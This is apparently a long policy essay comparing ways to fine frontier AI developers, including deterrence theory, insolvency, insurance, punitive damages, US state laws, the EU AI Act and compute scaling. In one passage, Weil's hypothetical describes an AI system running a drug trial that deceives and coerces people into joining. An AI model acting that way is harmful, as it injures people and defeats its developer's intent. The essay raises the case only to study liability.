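Stigler's argument supports graded fines more than it supports measuring risk. A statute with a low maximum fine for late paperwork, a higher one for skipped tests and a much higher one for disabled safeguards would also give developers a reason to stop at the smaller offence. A separate fine for each violation would do the same. Stigler compared penalties with the offender's gain, and his rule was that committing a larger offence should never bring a net profit. A regulator could follow that rule without estimating the risk of a catastrophe in dollars.

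### When the developer cannot pay

Developer B would owe $800 million but is worth only $50 million. Shavell (1986) analysed how such defendants behave in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since $30,000 is all anyone can collect.

In Shavell's model, spending x on care lowers the probability of an accident, written here as q(x). If the accident would do harm H, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

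x + q(x) · H.

A company that must pay for any accident it causes, but has assets of only y, minimises

x + q(x) · min(y, H).

When a company's assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, it spends too little on care. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

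A developer's limited assets weaken a fine for harm that has occurred far more than they weaken a fine for added risk. Suppose skipping a test adds a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident, or $200 million of expected harm. If B owes a fine only after the accident, skipping the test adds at most 2 per cent of the $50 million it can pay, or $1 million, to its expected payment. The test costs $2 million, so B skips it. If B instead owes the fine whenever the regulator finds that it skipped the test, which has a 25 per cent chance of happening, its expected payment is $12.5 million, and B runs the test.

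Shavell found a similar difference between two liability rules. Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to take care less when it is liable only for negligence, because it owes nothing if it takes proper care. When a company is liable for every accident, care only makes liability less likely. A fine for skipping a required test works like the negligence rule, because B can avoid it entirely by running the test.

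So B's inability to pay is a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for this test. The objection would hold if the detection probability were below 4 per cent or the test cost more than $12.5 million, because B would then skip the test even though it prevents $200 million of expected harm.

Limited assets also remove marginal deterrence for the worst violations. At 25 per cent detection, any violation that adds more than $12.5 million of expected harm would cost B its entire $50 million if detected. Once B has committed one such violation, a second adds nothing to its expected penalty unless it raises the chance of detection. In the magazine Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues similarly that if damages from a disaster would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be.

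B's owners might also keep its assets low on purpose, for instance by training the model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The law could hold the parent company responsible. Pommey (2026) models a regulator that can penalise both the owner of a firm and the person the owner hires to take precautions. Pommey shows that how the regulator divides the penalty between them matters when they may be unable to pay, whereas in standard theory it makes no difference.

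Another remedy is to bar companies with few assets from the market. Shavell warns that this would also exclude companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average, though not for the worst accident. A law requiring developers to hold $800 million in assets would shut out most startups, including careful ones. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive for the state and requires a criminal conviction.

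### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to insure against the damage their models might do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000. A fairly priced policy that covers $500,000 costs $5,000, so the person pays for more of the expected harm, and does so before any harm occurs.

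Suppose the law requires Developer B to carry $1 billion of cover. Skipping the test adds a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would use up the whole policy, so a fair premium rises by $20 million if the insurer knows B skipped it. B then runs the test, which costs only $2 million. But if the insurer can't tell whether B ran the test, the premium is the same either way, and B saves $2 million by skipping the test. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no care at all if its insurer cannot observe its care. Compulsory insurance can therefore make accidents more likely.

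B might also be unable to afford the premium. If a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident remained after the test, a fair premium would be $10 million, or a fifth of what B is worth. Shavell notes that compulsory insurance can drive out companies whose activity does more good than harm, because they cannot pay the premium in advance.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, studied when insurance makes an industry safer even though insured companies have less reason to be careful. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing cover. He thinks they could do this for frontier AI, but only if the law requires developers to buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. His proposal excludes insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself (pure captives).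 Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

No private insurer could cover the largest disasters in full. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that private insurers pay the first layers of a loss and the government pays the rest, as in the US scheme for nuclear accidents. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models. Those scores would help insurers judge how dangerous a model is, but not necessarily whether the developer follows its own safety procedures.

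Insurance would pay victims but probably not fines. Shavell observes that contracts may be void if they protect people from the consequences of conduct that offends public policy. Insurance that paid a developer's fines for skipping safety tests might well be void for that reason. An insurance requirement would therefore achieve, through the premium, part of what a risk-based fine would, but it would not make the $800 million fine any easier to collect. According to Harvard College's announcement of a February 2026 talk, Weil favours insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. That would tie a developer's costs to a measure of risk even if the fine were based on something else.

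### Punitive damages for risks too large to compensate

Weil's best-known proposal concerns punitive damages, which a court can add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter the defendant. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. He would therefore use punitive damages to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a related but smaller accident happens.

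Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them become ill and sue. The accident is small, but it reveals that the system pursues its goals in ways its developer did not intend. If deploying it also created a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would have the developer pay one millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, divided among the cases related to that risk. A plaintiff's share would be

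S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

Here N is the expected harm that the developer could never compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves that risk, E_P is 1. If halving the injury reduces the risk by 10 per cent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable injuries.

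Suppose N is $100 million and the plaintiff suffered $2 million of the $10 million in total compensable harm. If E_P equals E_A, the plaintiff receives one-fifth of N, or $20 million. If precautions against this injury reduce the catastrophic risk twice as much as the average, the award is $40 million.

Weil's formula bases the payment on measured risk, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it before training or deployment, even though the developer pays after an accident. He suggests using evaluations to estimate the chance that a system is able to cause each type of catastrophe and the chance that it would do so if able. Adding up the expected harm from each type gives a minimum for N, because the evaluators may have missed some types.

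Trout (2024) doubts that this would work. He argues that such an unprecedented use of punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary so much that developers may find it safer to invest in lawyers than in precautions. Weil concedes, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He addresses this with the E_P term, which limits large awards to injuries whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

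The sums could themselves bankrupt a developer. At an illustrative $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so a one in a million chance of those deaths would cost $80 billion. Developer B could afford less than a thousandth of that, which may be one reason Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance.

The mechanism also depends on a smaller accident happening first. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that it would not work for catastrophes unlikely to be preceded by one. A civil penalty for added risk would not have this gap, because a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a test even if the model has not yet hurt anyone.

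## Fixed caps and shares of revenue

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Each law sets a fixed dollar cap on fines and leaves the court to choose an amount below it based on how severe the violation was. None calculates fines from training cost or an estimate of risk. The European Union's AI Act, adopted a few months before the veto, caps fines at a share of the developer's worldwide revenue.

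### California's $1 million cap

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

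The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four violations for which a large developer can be fined: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report a safety incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

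The state can fine a developer for a missing document without showing harm or imminent danger, which SB 1047 would have required. But the maximum fine is far lower than under SB 1047, which would have allowed $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

The Act does not define severity. A court could look at the danger the violation created, the harm that followed, or whether the company knew what it was doing. An earlier version was more definite. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, proposed these maximums:

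| | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | $100,000 | $1 million, then $10 million for later ones |

A developer would also have had 30 days to correct a first violation of the mildest kind, such as a late report, without paying a fine. Prosecutors seeking the highest fines would have had to prove that a material risk existed, but not how large it was. The grid was a simple way to tie fines to risk, and it would have given a company that had already made a harmless mistake a reason to avoid more dangerous violations.

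By September, the bill no longer included the July grid. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. But the final law is more lenient than the July grid only towards developers who knowingly create a material risk more than once. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was $1 million in both versions, and the maximum for an unknowing, harmless violation rose from $10,000 to $1 million. Courts would presumably keep fines for harmless violations low if they took the word "severity" seriously.

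The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined. Smaller companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations have to publish a short report on each new model and report safety incidents within 15 days, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. In its findings, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and suggests passing another law if that happens.

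### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. That version, as given in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), based penalties on the "severity of the violation" and let the Attorney General seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

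The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They also replaced the test for a large developer, which had been spending more than $100 million on compute, with California's test of $500 million in revenue. A startup that has spent $300 million on compute and has $50 million in annual revenue would have been a large developer under the old test but is not under the new one.

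The amendments also weakened developers' duties. The original Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the technology policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the removal of that ban as perhaps the most significant change. A $30 million cap makes more sense for releasing a dangerous model than for publishing a report late, so part of the reduction may reflect the weaker duties. The Forum reports that the amended penalties still depend on severity.

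Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* combines California's wording, "dependent upon the severity of the violation", with New York's maximums of $1 million and $3 million. It also adds a fine for failing to have an annual independent audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its duties, including the audit, start only in 2028.

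Because Illinois has a higher maximum for repeat violations, five separate violations could cost a company up to $13 million there ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four), compared with $5 million in California. As with SB 1047, it isn't clear what counts as one violation. If a developer leaves its framework unpublished for 100 days, a court could count that as one violation or 100.

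New York and Illinois avoid this problem for one duty. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and how to contact them, and a state agency can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. After a year the total would be $365,000, less than the maximum for a first violation of the other duties.

### Federal bills and enforcement

WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois law, said Congress and the president had so far been unwilling to pass similar legislation. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes one federal proposal, under which the government would license and oversee private auditors for large developers.

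The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has a very different kind of penalty, a minimum that grows each day. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing a system, and a developer that broke this rule would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. If the violation lasted more than 40 days, the fine would exceed $40 million, the amount needed to deter Developer A in the running example.

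A federal law could also remove the state penalties, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A December 2025 White House executive order already uses a litigation task force and conditions on federal funding to pressure states over AI laws that the administration considers excessive.

Authorities have had little time to enforce these laws. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two states cannot impose fines before 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. No fine under either law seems to have become public by early October 2026, so nobody yet knows how a court will interpret "severity".

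### The European Union's share of revenue

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its total worldwide turnover (revenue) in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of €500 million or less. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million.

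The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine providers for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. This makes obstructing an investigation expensive, which matters because the probability of detection depends partly on what investigators can see.

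When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including those in the EU's code of practice for these models. The fine must be proportionate. Before imposing it, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

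Revenue sets the ceiling on the fine, and risk can affect the amount below it through "gravity", much as it does through "severity" in the American laws. The Act doesn't give a formula for gravity or duration. Counting duration is an advantage over the state caps, because the Commission can fine a provider more for a year-long violation than for a week-long one without having to decide how many violations occurred.

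### The case for a fixed cap

A company's lawyers can read a fixed cap from the statute. Nobody has to count processor-hours, decide whether training cost includes a teacher model, or argue about which subsidiaries' sales to include. If the state and the company disagree about a violation's severity, at most $1 million is at stake, which is probably not worth a long trial with expert witnesses.

Low caps are also easier to pass. SB 53 had the support of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as well as labour and AI safety groups. Despite the cut in the maximum, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill in September 2025, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider after the latest amendments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* concludes that the narrower bill satisfied some critics but not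 all. It is hard to know how much the lower cap helped the new law pass, because Newsom had not objected to SB 1047's penalties when he vetoed it.

Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million per violation "a high ceiling for penalties" and says it should encourage companies to comply before the state acts. That is plausible for most of what SB 53 requires, because publishing a document is cheap and anyone can check a company's website for it. If a developer saves $100,000 by not writing a report and has a 90 per cent chance of being caught, any fine above about $111,000 is enough to deter it.

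The same $1 million cap applies to the duty to follow the framework, but this duty is different because breaking it can save millions of dollars and will often be hard for outsiders to detect. A framework may promise months of testing and strict security for model weights.

### Is $1 million too little?

Developer A would skip its test under the California cap even if it were certain to be caught, because skipping saves $10 million and the fine is at most $1 million. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is only $250,000. The state would have to prove more than 40 separate violations, and win the maximum for each, for the expected fine to exceed the savings.

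Larger developers have even less reason to fear the fine. California cannot impose it on companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in under 18 hours, and one with annual revenue of $70 billion would do so in about seven and a half minutes.

Comparing a fine with revenue shows that the company can easily pay it. Whether the fine deters a violation depends on what the company gains from the violation, as Becker argued. For a developer this size, the gain may come mainly from releasing a model earlier. Suppose a company with $70 billion in annual revenue skips a check and releases its model a week sooner, raising that week's sales by 0.1 per cent. The extra revenue is about $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine in California.

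The cap also looks low next to the harm the law is meant to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the h/p rule, with a 25 per cent chance of detection, a $1 million fine is enough only if the violation adds no more than $250,000 of expected harm, which is equivalent to a 1 in 4,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. If the expected harm is greater, the right fine is above the cap, and a court cannot impose it even if it considers severity.

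### Other reasons to obey

A developer that breaks the law risks more than a civil penalty. The state can ask a court to stop the violation, customers can leave, and victims can sue. If these threats are strong enough, it may not matter much that the fine is small.

Injunctions are potentially the most expensive remedy, since a company that has to withdraw its main product could lose far more than $1 million in a day. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act provided for them, but SB 53's penalty clause does not. SB 53, like the Illinois law, preserves remedies under other laws, so California's Attorney General could seek an injunction under the state's general law against unfair business practices, though a court would have to agree that it applies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can seek an injunction under SB 53. That would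 protect the employee, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the company from running the model.

A violation will not hurt a company's reputation with customers until a lawsuit or leak makes it public. If the Attorney General sues, banks and hospitals may not want to buy from a company that the state accuses of ignoring its own safety rules. Most of the state's other information is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law, and the yearly summary of incidents leaves out companies' names.

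Lawsuits by victims could in principle be enough to make Developer A run the test without a fine. Skipping it adds $20 million of expected harm. If victims could recover all of their losses, A would expect to pay $20 million in damages, twice what it saves by skipping the test. A would still skip it if they could recover less than about half, and they may well recover less. Victims of a cyberattack would have to show that the model made a difference and that the developer should pay for a crime somebody else committed. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits based on the AI laws themselves, so victims there have to rely on ordinary negligence law. A published framework could help them, because it shows what the developer considered a reasonable precaution.

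Damages do little to deter Developer B, because it could afford to pay so little after an accident that skipping the test would still save it money.

These other threats make low caps easier to defend for large companies whose failures would be visible and whose victims could prove their case. The threats are weakest for violations that stay secret or that raise the risk of a disaster without causing one. Civil penalties can address those violations even though damages claims cannot.

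### The case for a share of revenue

A maximum fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the developer's sales, so the legislature does not have to vote to raise it. Revenue also appears in accounts that companies already prepare for investors and tax authorities, and it is a better measure of what a company can pay than training cost is.

Becker would object that a company's size should not affect the fine. But a larger company often gains more from a violation, as the early release shows, and revenue here sets only the maximum. A high maximum lets the Commission impose a large fine for a serious violation, and proportionality should keep the fine low for a minor one.

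The EU's rule would deter both developers in the running example if A has revenue of $5 billion and B has $20 million. The table assumes that a euro equals a dollar and that regulators always impose the maximum.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum in California | $1 million | None, because revenue is too low |
| Expected fine at 25% detection | $0.25 million | $0 |
| Maximum in the EU | $150 million | $15 million |
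| Expected fine at 25% detection | $37.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Saving from skipping the test | $10 million | $2 million |
| Does the California fine deter? | No | No |
| Does the EU fine deter? | Yes | Yes |

The fixed cap of €15 million deters B, whereas 3 per cent of B's revenue, only $0.6 million, would not. The margin is small, and B would skip the test if it cost $4 million, even though the test prevents $200 million of expected harm. Also, B would have to run the test only if the Commission designated its model as posing systemic risk, because $8 million buys about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at the prices used earlier, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

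Revenue has some weaknesses that training cost doesn't. A developer that gives its model away, or uses it only internally, may have no revenue. In the EU it would still face the €15 million maximum, but it would not count as a large developer under the American laws, however dangerous its model. The previous year's revenue also understates the size of a fast-growing company. If sales triple in a year, 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover is only 1 per cent of the current year's.

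A company's revenue may also have little to do with AI. Suppose two companies break the same rule with similar models. One sells only AI services and earns $5 billion a year, while the other earns $400 billion, mostly from advertising and phones. The maximum is $150 million for the first company and $12 billion for the second. The second can afford a larger penalty, but its violation is not 80 times worse.

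A developer facing a revenue-based fine could move its AI work into a subsidiary with few sales. SB 53 guards against this in its coverage threshold by adding up the revenue of all companies under common control. Article 101 refers only to the provider's own turnover, so whether the parent's sales count could be disputed.

### Research spending as a measure of size

A legislature could instead measure a company's size by what it spends on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that safety laws should cover large developers rather than individual models above a compute threshold. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced, general AI. They use spending to decide which companies a law should cover and do not suggest basing fines on it.

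They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models like o1 also do better when they have more computing time to work on an answer, which a count of training compute does not include. Some dangers do not come from a particular model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

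Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company's spending to change more slowly than its models do, so legislators could revise the threshold less often. The new state laws adopt part of this approach. They still require a model above 10²⁶ operations, but they combine this with a test of company revenue, and the framework has to cover topics including internal governance and the theft of model weights.

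Basing fines on research spending would solve some of the problems with the other two bases. A developer with no sales would still have a base. Nobody would have to divide the cost of a shared base model among several products, because the total would include all of them, along with abandoned runs and teacher models. A company with a large phone business would pay according to its AI work alone. With a cap of 3 per cent, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research would face a maximum fine of $30 million.

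Total spending on AI research would be harder to establish than revenue, however. Companies do not usually report it separately, and the example definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan offer covers work on models with abilities comparable to or better than "typical human cognition", a phrase whose meaning could be disputed in court for years. The total would also include safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would bring back the disputes over what counts as safety work. If the $8 million that Developer B spent on its model were all its research spending for the year, its maximum fine would be $240,000.

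## Does training cost follow the harm a model can do?

A fine based on training cost is larger for a more dangerous model only if extra compute makes models more capable and more capable models do more harm. Researchers have good evidence that compute raises capability on average. How much harm a capable model does is far less certain, because it also depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has.

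### More compute, more capability

Scaling laws are statistical relationships between training compute and a model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts data). Heim and Koessler explain that models with lower loss tend to have greater abilities, and that many abilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm as well as good. People also rely more heavily on capable models, so a failure affects more of them.

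Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). For models that share the same algorithms and data, they assume that

C = k · log F + b

where C is the capability score, F the training compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. The constant k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Using natural logarithms, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 points. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and its successor GPT-5 scored 2.65.

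More compute does make models more capable, but each further step in capability costs ten times as much as the last. A fine set as a percentage of training cost also rises tenfold at each step. It would match the harm only if harm rose tenfold too, and nobody has shown that it does. Ho and colleagues also relate their score to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Combining their two formulas gives a rough estimate that a model trained with ten times the compute can handle tasks about four times as long. If harm grew at that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would face ten times the maximum fine of a $100 million model for about four times the harm.

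Comparisons between companies also support a link. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less compute can copy published methods and train on rivals' outputs, but Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also grown, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

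These are company totals, but a penalty under SB 1047 would have depended on the cost of one model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving customers. The success of the biggest spenders therefore better supports basing penalties on something like research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using to decide which companies are covered, than on the training cost of a single model.

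### Cheap models that match expensive ones

Individual models fit the pattern much less closely. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which publishes a rescaled version of the same capability score. The last column shows the penalty at SB 1047's 10 per cent rate, using the earlier price of about $139 million for 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Maximum fine |
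|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | $2.9 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $69 million |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 | $0.7 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | $9.2 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $0.8 million |

Grok 4 and this version of Qwen3 came out in the same month. Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute, yet their scores differ by less than two points, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the compute.

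Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", because developers of closed models rarely publish how much compute they used. Even if its figure for Grok 4 were five times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 20 times as much compute as Qwen3. A better objection is that the score measures general ability, not danger. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test that used images. Two models with the same score could therefore differ a lot in how much they help a hacker.

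A developer can get a better model from a smaller training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a company could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and no increase in post-training spending. A maximum fine of 10 per cent of training cost would fall from $20.2 million to $2.2 million, although the model would be no safer.

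GPT-4.5's size did not guarantee its quality either. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary. At first, a company could triple its post-training for very little money. Once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, tripling it costs almost as much as tripling the whole budget, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. But the link between cost and quality had loosened before GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

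### How quickly the fine would shrink

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. Ho and colleagues put it at about 6-fold a year, with a range from no reduction to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record low compute. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold.

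Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today, so its developer faces a maximum fine of $50 million. The next table shows what a developer would pay to match that model three years later, if the price of compute stays the same.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Training cost after three years | Maximum fine (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $50 million |
| 2-fold | $62.5 million | $6.25 million |
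| 6-fold | $2.3 million | $230,000 |
| 16-fold | $122,000 | $12,000 |
| 60-fold | $2,300 | $230 |

The last two rows are hard to believe as forecasts. MIRI's figures come from a short period in which developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and a gain like that may not recur every year. The author expects about a 20-fold reduction over the next year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold. But even a 2-fold reduction each year would cut the maximum fine by seven-eighths in three years.

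The coverage threshold would fail for the same reason. If the cost of matching a model fell 6-fold each year, a developer could match the $500 million model for less than SB 1047's $100 million minimum after about 11 months. If it fell 2-fold each year, this would take two years and four months.

The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on k, which researchers have measured in only a few families of models. Ho and colleagues get a 4-fold yearly reduction using the Llama 2 family alone and a 20-fold one using Llama 3.1 alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that developers may train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work, which would make progress look faster than it is. Its author, Anson Ho, gives a best guess of a 10-fold reduction a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

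The maximum fine for a cheap copy of a model may not fall as fast as headline figures for algorithmic progress suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the innovations they tested or found in the literature explained less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that save more compute the larger the model is. If so, developers of small models benefit less from these methods than the headline figures imply.

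A legislature could try to keep the fine steady by raising the rate every year. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that lawmakers provide for updating thresholds and, if necessary, replacing the metrics behind them. For fines, the right adjustment is hard to choose because it depends on how fast compute needs fall. After three years, the rate would have to be 8 times as high if compute needs had halved each year, and 216 times as high if they had fallen 6-fold each year. With a 216-fold adjustment, a developer that still spent $500 million on a model would face a maximum fine of $10.8 billion.

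The shrinking fine mainly affects developers that follow the leaders. A leading company usually uses better methods to build a stronger model for the same money, rather than to rebuild last year's model more cheaply. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January. At a 6-fold yearly reduction, the cost of matching a $500 million model falls to about $275 million in four months. The maximum fine would then be $27.5 million, less than the $40 million needed to deter Developer A from skipping its test.

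The lag may be longer for the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese developers, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. That suggests the gap can close quickly, though the model may not have been as good at hacking as it was on those benchmarks.

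The same capability may also do less harm three years later. Heim and Koessler point out that risk depends partly on how well society has adapted. If software companies have used newer models to find and fix their weaknesses, a three-year-old hacking model will find fewer targets, and a lower fine would be reasonable. But a fine based on training cost would fall as fast as algorithms improved, whether or not society had adapted. Defences against a new disease, for example, could take much longer to build than a cheaper model with the same capability.

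### Distillation, longer answers and biology models

Some methods, of which distillation is the best known, weaken the link between training cost and capability even without general progress in the field. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that distillation can let a company nearly match the full range of a leading model's abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators assume distillation reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold.

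Very small copies lose much of the original model's ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. R1 scored 80 per cent on a mathematics competition, while a version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 70 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent.

These findings make Developer B an extreme case. B spent $8 million on its model. If its teacher cost $500 million, distillation alone would be unlikely to give B all of the teacher's abilities for less than a sixtieth of the cost. But Epoch AI also notes that the savings can be much larger for narrow abilities. B's model might match its teacher at one dangerous task even if it is poor at most others, and that would be enough to cause the $200 million of added harm in the example.

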